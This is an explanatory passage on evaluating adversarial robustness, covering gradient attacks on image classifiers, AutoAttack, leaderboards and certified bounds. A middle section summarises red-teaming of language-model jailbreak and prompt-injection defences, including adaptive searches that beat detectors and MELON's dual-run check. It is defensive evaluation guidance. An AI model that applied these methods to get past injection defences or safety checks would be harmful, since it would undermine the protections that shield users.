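The model classified all ten images in the example correctly before the attack. Real test sets include images that the model gets wrong without any attack, and researchers differ in how they count them. Robust accuracy normally counts them as failures. Holistic AI leaves them out, so its "adversarial accuracy" is the share of originally correct images that stay correct. Ben Braiek and Khomh's robustness score, in *Machine Learning Robustness* (2024), divides accuracy under perturbation by ordinary accuracy, which has much the same effect.

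Models can rank differently depending on whether accuracy under attack is measured over all images or only those each model originally got right. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers in several ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. One training method, clean logit pairing, gave 81.47% ordinary accuracy and 49.05% under attack. Another, adversarial logit pairing, gave 73.98% and 48.41%. Clean logit pairing is slightly ahead over all images, but adversarial logit pairing is ahead, by 65% to 60%, over the images each model originally got right. An attacker who wants errors doesn't need to attack an image that is already wrong, which is a good reason to count all images. Counting only the originally correct ones is useful for studying how much damage the attack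 itself does, but a model's score then rises if it gets its most fragile images wrong from the start.

### How a gradient attack finds a small change

The minimum distance is very hard to compute exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it by attacking the model. With white-box access, they usually do this by following the gradient.

The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. For the stop sign photograph and a limit of three grey levels, the attacker:

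1. computes the gradient of the error for all 65,536 pixels;
2. keeps only the sign of each number, plus or minus;
3. brightens each pixel marked plus by three levels and darkens each pixel marked minus by three;
4. moves any value below 0 or above 255 back into that range;
5. gives the new picture to the classifier and checks the label.

In symbols, leaving out the fourth step,

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

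The method uses only the sign of the gradient because of the $L_\infty$ limit. Close to $x$, the error is roughly linear in the pixels, so a change $\delta$ adds about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$ to it, where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$. Each $\delta_i$ can take any value from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The sum therefore reaches its maximum, $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, when every $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$.

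Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose changing one pixel by one grey level changes the error by only 0.0001. Changing it by three levels then changes the error by a negligible 0.0003. But if all 65,536 pixels change by three levels, each in the direction that raises the error, the total is nearly 20. On the usual logarithmic scale, an error above 0.7 means the model gives the correct label less than an even chance. Random static of the same strength would typically change the error by less than 0.08, because about half the pixel changes would raise the error and half would lower it, nearly cancelling out. Real networks are not linear, so 20 is only a rough guide, but the calculation shows why a model can pass a test with random noise and fail against an attacker.

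*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes the same contrast geometrically. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each label. The border of the region containing a typical image is far from that image in most random directions but very near in a few directions.

Using a single step and a limit of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale (about 64 grey levels), Goodfellow and colleagues made a simple classifier of handwritten digits get 99.9% of the altered images wrong and a neural network get 89.4% wrong. They argued that such a large limit was acceptable because the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them.

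At smaller limits, one step may find very few adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner point out that FGSM is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change. With it, Bastani and colleagues found one adversarial example among 10,000 test images for LeNet at 20 grey levels, whereas their own search gave an adversarial frequency of 7.15%. FGSM cannot estimate severity either, since all the examples they found with it were exactly ε away from the original. An attacker can look for a smaller step in the same direction, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes, but a different direction might need an even smaller change.

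### Many small steps

The gradient gives the slope only at the starting picture. After the attacker has moved every pixel by eight grey levels, the slope may be quite different, and some pixels may have gone the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) reduces this problem by taking small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

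$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of a step and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns a picture that has gone over the limit to the nearest permitted one. For $L_\infty$ this is simple. Suppose a pixel starts at 100, the limit is 8 and each step is 2. The pixel may take any value from 92 to 108. After four upward steps it is at 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection sets it back to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes it down to 106. With FGSM the attacker would have committed to 108 at the start.

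PGD can still stop at a damaging picture that is not the worst one allowed, so the attacker repeats the search from several random starting points within the limit and keeps the most damaging result. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 starting points for each of several images. The final pictures clearly differed, but their errors were very similar. The researchers inferred that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better, though they could not rule out isolated pictures with far larger errors.

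A PGD run at one limit shows only whether the attack succeeds on each image. To estimate the minimum distance, a tester can repeat the run at different limits. If PGD succeeds at 8 grey levels and fails at 4, the tester tries 6, and if that succeeds, 5. If 5 fails, the estimate is 6. The tester can also search for the smallest successful change directly. Carlini and Wagner describe an early method in which the attacker minimises a weighted sum of the squared distance and the error in reaching a chosen wrong label, then adjusts the weight until the successful change is as small as possible.

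Whichever method the tester uses, the errors go in one direction. A successful attack proves that a change of that size is enough, but a failed attack does not prove that no such change exists. Measured distances are therefore too large if they are wrong at all, and measured robust accuracy is too high. On the original LeNet, an older search that Bastani and colleagues used for comparison gave an adversarial frequency of 1.32%, less than a fifth of what their own found. (A certified radius errs the other way, because it is a distance within which someone has proved that no attack works.)

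### The curve of accuracy against ε

A tester who has the minimum distance for every image can plot robust accuracy at every limit without running more attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed this kind of graph. Models A and B would appear on it as two descending step curves that cross three times.

Crossings also occur among real models. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compares published CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in different ways to resist attacks. The table gives their robust accuracy at three limits, all within the range that CIFAR-10 papers normally use.

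| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several distances | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first when the limit is one grey level and last when it is eight. Risse and colleagues also proved that no fixed list of limits removes the problem in general. For any two lists with no limit in common, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that the first classifier is better at every limit on the first list and worse at every limit on the second. Yet of the 22 papers on adversarial robustness they examined from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results for only one limit.

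The full curve can also reveal that developers have tuned a model to the test, which a single score cannot do. If training pushes the minimum distances just past the official limit, the score at that limit improves although the model is hardly safer. Risse and colleagues saw the curve's slope change near the training limit on two of four data sets and took it as a possible sign of such tuning. Plotting the curve does not prevent developers from tuning a model this way.

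A curve still depends on the choice of distance. In the same study, one model was more robust than another at an $L_\infty$ limit of 2/255 but less robust at an $L_2$ limit of 0.1, although the general pattern of the curves was similar for both distances. The curve also cannot show which limit matters. Risse and colleagues found that the customary limits had become standard without, to their knowledge, anyone giving reasons for them. The tester should use the threat model to justify the limit, and if it supports only a range of limits, should report the whole range.

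### Summarising the curve in one number

People who rank models will want a single number anyway. The simplest is the average robust accuracy over all limits from zero to ε. It follows directly from frequency and severity, because each failing image contributes its own distance and each surviving image contributes the full ε:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\rho(x) > t]\,dt = \frac{\phi\mu + (1-\phi)\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

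Up to ε = 8, this average is 75% for A and about 94% for B, so B scores much higher even though A does better at ε = 8 itself. The average suits a tester who does not know the attacker's limit and considers every value from zero to eight equally likely. If the attacker is known to be able to change pixels by eight levels, he will use all eight, and the relevant figures are still 70% for A and 50% for B.

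*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) proposes adversarial hypervolume, a measure that also takes the model's confidence into account. At each limit, the tester searches for the change that most reduces the margin, which is the probability the model assigns to the correct label minus the highest probability it assigns to any other. Negative margins count as zero. The hypervolume is approximately the average of these worst-case margins over the range of limits, which Guo and colleagues divided into ten equal steps. Suppose two models both fail on an image at nine grey levels, but at eight levels one has a margin of 0.7 and the other 0.02. Robust accuracy at eight levels is the same for both, but hypervolume distinguishes them.

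The extra detail in hypervolume can reverse a ranking based on robust accuracy. Guo and colleagues tested models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and one of their own. Among three networks of the same type on CIFAR-10, at an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, the one with the highest robust accuracy (57.71%) had the lowest hypervolume (0.364). Their own model had the lowest robust accuracy (54.70%) and the highest hypervolume (0.462).

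But a model can be confident without being safe. When Guo and colleagues left the synthetic images out of their own model's training data, its hypervolume rose to 0.563 while its robust accuracy fell to 40.84%. They attributed this to overconfidence and concluded that an evaluation needs both measures. The definition of hypervolume allows it to rise without any gain in robustness. If a developer multiplies the scores from which a network computes its probabilities by a constant above one, every positive margin increases but no label changes, and an attacker still needs exactly the same changes to the input. Hypervolume is therefore a poor basis for comparing models unless the tester has checked that the models' confidence means the same thing.

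Probabilistic robustness measures how a model handles random changes to an input instead of the worst one. It is the probability that the model still gives the correct label after a change drawn at random from a stated distribution. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents it as a middle way between ordinary training, which gives accurate but brittle models, and adversarial training, which makes models more robust but somewhat less accurate. The model has to withstand most changes but not all. A related score is the share of inputs for which the probability of an error is at most some tolerance, such as 1%.

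The probability of failure measures what share of the inputs near an image the model gets wrong, which the minimum distance cannot, but it tells us much less about how well the model withstands an attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier kept the correct label under 97.64% of random changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, counting only images it had originally classified correctly. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. Training on images with random noise raised the figure for random changes to 99.12% but left robust accuracy at zero. Adversarial training with PGD raised the figure for random changes to 99.63% and robust accuracy to 46.34%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.85% to 83.83%.

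Even an attacker who cannot compute gradients may find an error despite a small tolerance. If 1% of random changes to an image cause an error, the image passes at a tolerance of 1%, but an attacker who submits 300 such changes has about a 95% chance of causing at least one error.

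## Running an attack strong enough to count

Because a failed attack shows only that one particular search found nothing, every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. If $A$ is the set of attacks that the tester ran, and $a(x_i)$ is the altered input that attack $a$ produced from $x_i$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i)) = y_i] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{d(x',x_i)\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i].$$

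Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Running one more attack can only lower the measured value or leave it unchanged. A measured attack success rate is instead a lower bound on the true rate. Both bounds hold for the inputs in the test set, provided the tester counted only genuine successes.

A robust accuracy of 5% is thus a solid finding, but one of 95% may come from either a robust model or a weak attack, and readers have to examine the attack to tell which.

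### How defences came to look robust

By 2019, researchers had found faults in the evaluations of most published defences against adversarial examples, often soon after publication. Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a negative goal, because the developer has to show that no attack works. Developers who have worked hard on a defence tend to believe in it once the standard attacks fail. Carlini and colleagues advise them to try as hard as possible to break it at that point. Few other people will, since they estimate that only one paper re-evaluates old defences for every ten that propose new ones.

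A typical fault is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to an attack but does not remove the adversarial examples. Suppose the developers of the stop sign classifier round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel then almost never alters the rounded picture, so the gradient is zero, PGD has no direction to follow, and the tester sees the attack fail on every photograph. But a pixel at 103 rounds to 96 and one at 105 rounds to 112, so an attacker who may change pixels by three grey levels can shift some of the classifier's inputs by sixteen. To find such changes, the attacker keeps the rounding when checking the label and ignores it when calculating the gradient. Athalye and colleagues introduced this technique, known as BPDA, in their 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients.

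An attack strong enough to count is adaptive, meaning that its designer knew the defence and set out to beat it. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without adaptive attacks of very limited use. Existing attacks use settings chosen for existing defences, and those settings may fail against a new defence for reasons unrelated to its robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents how to adapt attacks to thirteen published defences. The researchers first read the paper on each defence for reasons it might still be vulnerable. They then wrote an error function that a gradient search could follow, ran the search, and revised the function after each failed attempt. They were judging the original evaluations, and allow that some of the defence techniques may still improve robustness.

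### AutoAttack

Adapting an attack takes skill. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. They designed AutoAttack to run without any decisions by the tester. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the usual error function is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The first steps are twice as large as the perturbation limit. At fixed checkpoints the program halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the error, or if progress has stalled, and continues from the most damaging picture so far.
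- Auto-PGD with a rescaled error function aims at up to nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB also uses gradients, but looks for the smallest change that alters the label instead of the most damaging change within the limit.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help according to the model's scores, and stops after 5,000 queries.

The rescaled error function is necessary because the usual one, cross-entropy, can itself mask gradients. Suppose a classifier gives the photograph a score of 400 for "stop sign", 200 for "speed limit" and 0 for "give way". The probability of "speed limit" is then about $e^{-200}$, which a computer working in single precision rounds to zero, and the gradient of the error becomes zero too. If the developer divided all three scores by 100, the label would stay the same, but the probability of "stop sign" would drop to 87% and PGD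 would work again. Croce and Hein therefore use a ratio of score differences:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct label and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Dividing every score by 100 does not change the ratio, which is −0.5 in both versions of the example.

AutoAttack's designers fixed all its settings, including the number of steps, and used the same values for every data set and model. This keeps a tester from picking a bad step size and mistaking the attack's failure for the model's strength.

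Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers that did not use randomness. For 48 of them, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in 8. For the other classifier, their figure was within 0.03 points of the developers' figure, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and much more computation. They also ran nine tests on classifiers with random components, averaging over repeated runs, and got lower figures than reported in all nine.

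The table shows robust accuracy for four of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, at a limit of about eight grey levels. The last row shows the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues.

| Ordinary accuracy | Reported by developers | Auto-PGD, usual error | Auto-PGD, rescaled error | FAB | Square Attack | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
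| 81.30% | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

Testing the model in the first row with only the usual error function would have given a figure of 89.48%, even though an attacker can fool that model on every image. In the third row, the combined figure is lower than the figure for any single attack because the attacks succeeded on different images. Carlini and colleagues therefore tell testers to take the worst result for each image before averaging, rather than average each attack separately and report the lowest average.

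Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. A later attack with 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD proved stronger on the third model, lowering its robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

### What the leaderboard scores are worth

That lower figure comes from RobustBench, which lists each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside its best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure from any attack the maintainers have accepted. As of April 2026, the best entry for CIFAR-10, a 2024 model, had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a limit of 8/255 and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. The best entry for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories instead of ten, was a 2023 model with a robust accuracy of 42.66% and an accuracy of 75.22% on unaltered images. Neither list had entries from after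 2024, so better models may exist elsewhere.

The model of Mądry and colleagues, published in 2018, scores 44.04% on the same CIFAR-10 list. The 2024 leader scores nearly 30 points higher, but it used a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images, compared with the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10's training set. An attacker can still fool it on about a quarter of the test images with changes of at most eight grey levels.

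AutoAttack never changes, so a developer can, perhaps by accident, produce a defence that beats it without being more robust. RobustBench invites adaptive attacks partly for this reason. It also generally excludes defences that use randomness or solve an optimisation problem for each input, since these often only make gradient attacks harder. MeanSparse, an add-on for finished models, shows why adaptive attacks are still necessary. The table compares three models with and without it.

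| Model without the add-on | Best known robust accuracy without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 2023 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack alone, the add-on would have ranked first on both lists. The adapted attack, Auto-PGD with BPDA, turned the apparent gain into a small loss in all three cases. Another CIFAR-10 entry's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers attacked the model its developers had built it on and reused the resulting images against it.

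### "The Attacker Moves Second"

With image classifiers, a program that needs little compute usually finds better attacks than a person can. Automating attacks on language models has so far been harder, because a pixel can change by a small amount, but text is made of separate tokens, and replacing one word can change the model's behaviour unpredictably. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on language models, sends the target 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to optimise a string of only 20 tokens. Many developers have avoided this much computation by testing their defences on a fixed list of old attacks.

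*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The original evaluations had reported attack success near zero for most of them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence with methods they thought likely to beat it.

All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, selects the promising ones and uses them to update the next proposals. The four families differ in who or what does the proposing:

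- Gradient methods use the model's parameters to choose which tokens to replace. The team used GCG, on one defence only.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model proposes attacks and training adjusts its parameters to favour those that score well. For each case the team ran 32 sessions of five attempts, and the attacking model received the part of the defence's own paper that explained how it worked.
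- Search methods keep a pool of earlier attempts and ask a language model to write variations on the better ones. A second model comments on each attempt and gives it a score from 1 to 10, because a bare "failed" would give the search nothing to build on.
- Human red-teaming means that people do the attacking. More than 500 took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

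The defences fall into four groups. Some add instructions to the prompt, for example by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Some train the model on known attacks. Some put a separate detector before or after the model. Others rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

| Approach | Defence | Success of the team's automated attacks |
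|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| | RPO | 98% with reinforcement learning, 96% with gradients |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tried |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Every case tried |
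| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign. AgentDojo is a set of simulated workplaces where an agent carries out a user's task while reading text that an attacker has planted. The 96% success rate comes from the same setting.

MELON illustrates Kerckhoffs's principle. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, the planted text must have caused them, and MELON raises an alarm. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about this design. When the team described the defence to the model, it soon found texts that took effect only in the first run, and success rose by 19 percentage points to 95%.

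The search succeeded on 69% of a selected group of scenarios and defences, and the human participants, taken together, succeeded on 100%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them worked on the challenges and a success by any one of them counted. However, the organisers had not told them which defences were in place.

Nasr and colleagues caution that the rates are not comparable between defences, because they followed each developer's own test procedure. They also gave attackers ample computing power and did not try to measure the resources an attack requires. Their results show that most of the original figures were far too optimistic, but not that every defence of these types must fail. They think detectors are still useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

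### Tests from 2026

Some developers now test new defences against adaptive attackers. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a search that receives an explanation of the defence, a summary of the actions it blocked, and 200 evaluations per case. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses a second language model as the attacker, which reads each reply and revises its next attempt.

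The defences that have done best so far work outside the language model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than 15,000 varied attacks would provide, because all of them came from one attacking system and a different method might succeed on its first attempt.

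*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tests Progent, a program that checks an agent's actions against a set of rules. Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks on a small open model from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers then wrote an adaptive attack aimed at the language model that updates Progent's rules, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They say the disguise they used on that model probably also made the agent less likely to obey the injected instructions, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack. They work for a company that builds its security tools on this type of defence, and they acknowledge that a stronger attack could still succeed. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

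The most demanding recent test, Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), used 16 attacking agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Each could test 20 texts per scenario, or 320 across all 16 agents. In each of 100 scenarios, they tried to make the target model carry out one specific action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor. Most of the actions were harmless in themselves, because the researchers wanted to know whether a model follows planted instructions at all, separately from whether it recognises dangerous ones.

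The table gives the share of scenarios in which two of the target models withstood every attempt.

| Model running the attack | Attempts | Gemini 3.8 Flash as target | Gemini 4 Argon as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 | 76% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 77% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 34% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 10% | 66% |

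A tester with any of the three weaker attackers would have reported that Gemini 4 Argon was perfectly robust. Only the attack improved from row to row. A language model's robustness score is therefore an upper bound, and it can go out of date whenever a better attacking model appears.

Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the safety filters and other protections that Google puts around its models, so a finished product might resist attacks better. In a separate comparison on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, they attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with those protections on, using a weaker attacking model. Their attack succeeded in six scenarios within 25 queries, while the only ready-made adaptive attack they could find succeeded in two.

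### A procedure for the tester

The following checks are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own checklist mechanically, because a worthless defence could satisfy every item on it. A failed check nearly always means that the attack needs fixing.

An evaluator should first check for blocked gradients by removing the limit on the size of the change and running the attack again. The attack should now succeed on every image, since the attacker could replace the stop sign with a real speed-limit sign. With a limit of half the pixel range, an attacker could turn every photograph the same flat grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. If the defence uses randomness, the evaluator should fix the random numbers and check that the attack works before restoring the randomness. Signs of a faulty evaluation include PGD doing worse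 than single-step FGSM, success falling as the limit grows, thousands of random changes turning up errors that the gradient search missed, and a gradient that is almost entirely zeros, as in the rounding example.

The next step is to raise the budget until the results level off. For an image classifier, this means doubling the number of steps and trying at least ten random starting points. Carlini and colleagues report that gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 generally level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, though they know of a case that took a million. A report that gives one score at one budget is suspect, and so is a curve that is still falling at its last point, as in the DeepMind test. Gemini 4 Argon's score there dropped from 87% to 66% when the number of attempts roughly doubled, so more attempts would probably lower it further.

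Letting an attacker learn from its successes can strengthen an attack on a language model, as can allowing more attempts. Kurakin and colleagues normally gave their attacking agents a fixed list of strategies that had worked before. When they let the strongest attackers start with an empty list and add each strategy that worked, the share of scenarios that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood fell from 34% to 5%. Real attackers learn from one victim to the next, so an evaluation that resets the attacker before every scenario will probably overstate the model's robustness.

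The next step is to compare white-box with black-box results. White-box attacks have more information, so they should do at least as well. If a black-box attack succeeds on an image where the gradient attack fails, the gradient attack has missed an adversarial example, and the tester should examine that image. This happened with the third classifier in the AutoAttack table. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.44%, against 32.34% for the best gradient attack, and later attacks brought it down to 7.40%. A smaller gap is less alarming but still worth checking. On the handwritten-digit model of Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein measured 88.56% with Square Attack and 90.57% with the best gradient attack.

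For language models, black-box attacks often do better at present. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared GCG, a white-box attack, with TAP, a black-box attack in which one language model writes attacks on another and revises them. Against a small open model, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%. They attribute the gap to GCG's unstable optimisation under a reasonable computing budget. A developer who tests a language model only with GCG may therefore be using the weaker attack, even though the test is white-box. Stronger attacking models wrote better injections, and some with safety training refused to write any. Injections optimised on small open models did not work on GPT-5, so a failed transfer attack is poor evidence of robustness.

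The fourth task is to adapt the attack to the defence. The tester should run the attack against the complete system, including any filters, and its error function or score should reward getting past every part. If a detector produces a confidence score, the attacker should see it. The tester should also try the new attack on a similar model without the defence, and on a defence that others have already broken, because an attack that fails there is too weak to test the new defence. Evaluations often go wrong because testers use the same attack that the developers used in training, or run several near-copies of one attack. In Progent's results, an adaptive attack did worse than the standard one it was meant to improve on, which is another sign of trouble. When this happens, the tester should count a success by either attack and keep working on the adaptive one.

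An automated attack's score can also rise without the attack getting better. While attacking StruQ, Nasr and colleagues' program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target more likely to echo the phrase but was not evidence of a weakness in the defence. The team checked all successful attacks by hand. A tester who skips this check may count false successes, and the result is then no longer an upper bound on robustness.

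Finally, the test should include human attackers who know how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers spend time attacking their own defence by hand and make it easy for outsiders to try. Testers should report how many people took part, how long they had, what they knew and what they could win, since "experts found no successful attack" could describe two colleagues working for an afternoon. They should also report whether people attacked this system directly or the testers reused old attacks. Kurakin and colleagues describe human red-teaming as close to saturation because fewer than 1% of the attacks from a public contest called the Gray Swan Arena succeed against recent Gemini models. But those are transfer attacks, which people developed against other models and had no chance to adapt to the new models' defences.

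## Proving that no attack within a limit succeeds

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit will alter a model's output for a given input. It holds against every attacker who keeps to the limit, including attackers who use methods nobody has invented yet. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the tester has such a proof. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound:

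$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, argue that the definition of robustness should depend only on the model and the classification problem, not on any testing tool. The middle quantity fits that description, and the outer two are only estimates of it.

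### Reading the gap

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) measured both bounds on the same networks. They first trained a "teacher" against attacks in the usual way, then trained a "student" of the same architecture to imitate the teacher and to be easier to prove things about. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

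| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

Of 10,000 images, the student is proven to classify 3,584 correctly under every allowed change. It gets 6,331 wrong, either unaltered or under attack. The remaining 85 are undecided because both the attack and the proof failed. A better attack could therefore lower the student's 36.69% accuracy under attack by at most 0.85 percentage points.

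The teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about zero to 41.99%. The lower figure is rough because the researchers tested the verifier on only ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each, and it proved none of them safe. A failed proof does not show that an attack exists, and the teacher is probably more robust than the student, since later attacks have not lowered AutoAttack's figure for the similarly trained model of Mądry and colleagues. But a buyer who needs a guarantee would have to take the student, which is nearly 20 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images.

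A wide gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can come from a weak attack, a weak proof method or both. If accuracy under attack is the lower of the two, the attack program or the proof program has a bug.

### Propagating bounds through the network

The simplest way to prove robustness is interval bound propagation (IBP). The verifier starts with the range of values each pixel may take, calculates the range of possible outputs for the first layer, and repeats this for each layer up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no allowed change to the pixels can change the predicted label.

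The ranges are safe but often too wide. Suppose a toy classifier sees one pixel $x$, with a value of 100. It gives "stop sign" a score of $x - 90$ and "speed limit" a score of $x - 95$, so "stop sign" always leads by 5. If the attacker may change the pixel by up to two levels, the scores range from 8 to 12 and from 3 to 7, and IBP proves the label safe. If the attacker may change it by up to three, they range from 7 to 13 and from 2 to 8. These ranges overlap, so IBP cannot certify the label, although no value of the pixel would change it. This happens because IBP computes each range separately, ignoring that both scores depend on the same pixel. In real networks, which have many layers, the excess width grows from one layer to the next.

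Linear bound propagation keeps track of that dependence by expressing each score as a formula in the pixels. Here, subtracting one formula from the other gives exactly 5. Real networks also contain nonlinear units. The most common, the ReLU, outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. If the bounds don't show whether the input is negative, the verifier can enclose the unit's output between two straight lines, which loses some precision. It can also treat the negative and positive cases separately, which avoids that loss but doubles the number of cases. Thirty such units could produce about a billion cases. Branch-and-bound programs split one unit at a time and drop any case that the bounds already prove safe.

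A complete method always reaches the right answer, given enough time. Incomplete methods are faster but may fail to certify a safe input. Complete verification is NP-hard, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that verifiers often cannot solve difficult cases within a reasonable computing budget.

The yearly verification competition gives an idea of what verification programs can currently handle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, in July 2026, was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. The CIFAR-100 task used networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and allowed 100 seconds per image. One network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but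 some of the questions about it concerned changes to a single pixel. Vision transformers, a newer type of image model, had to be much smaller, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and the limit on changes was one grey level. Their ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 60%.

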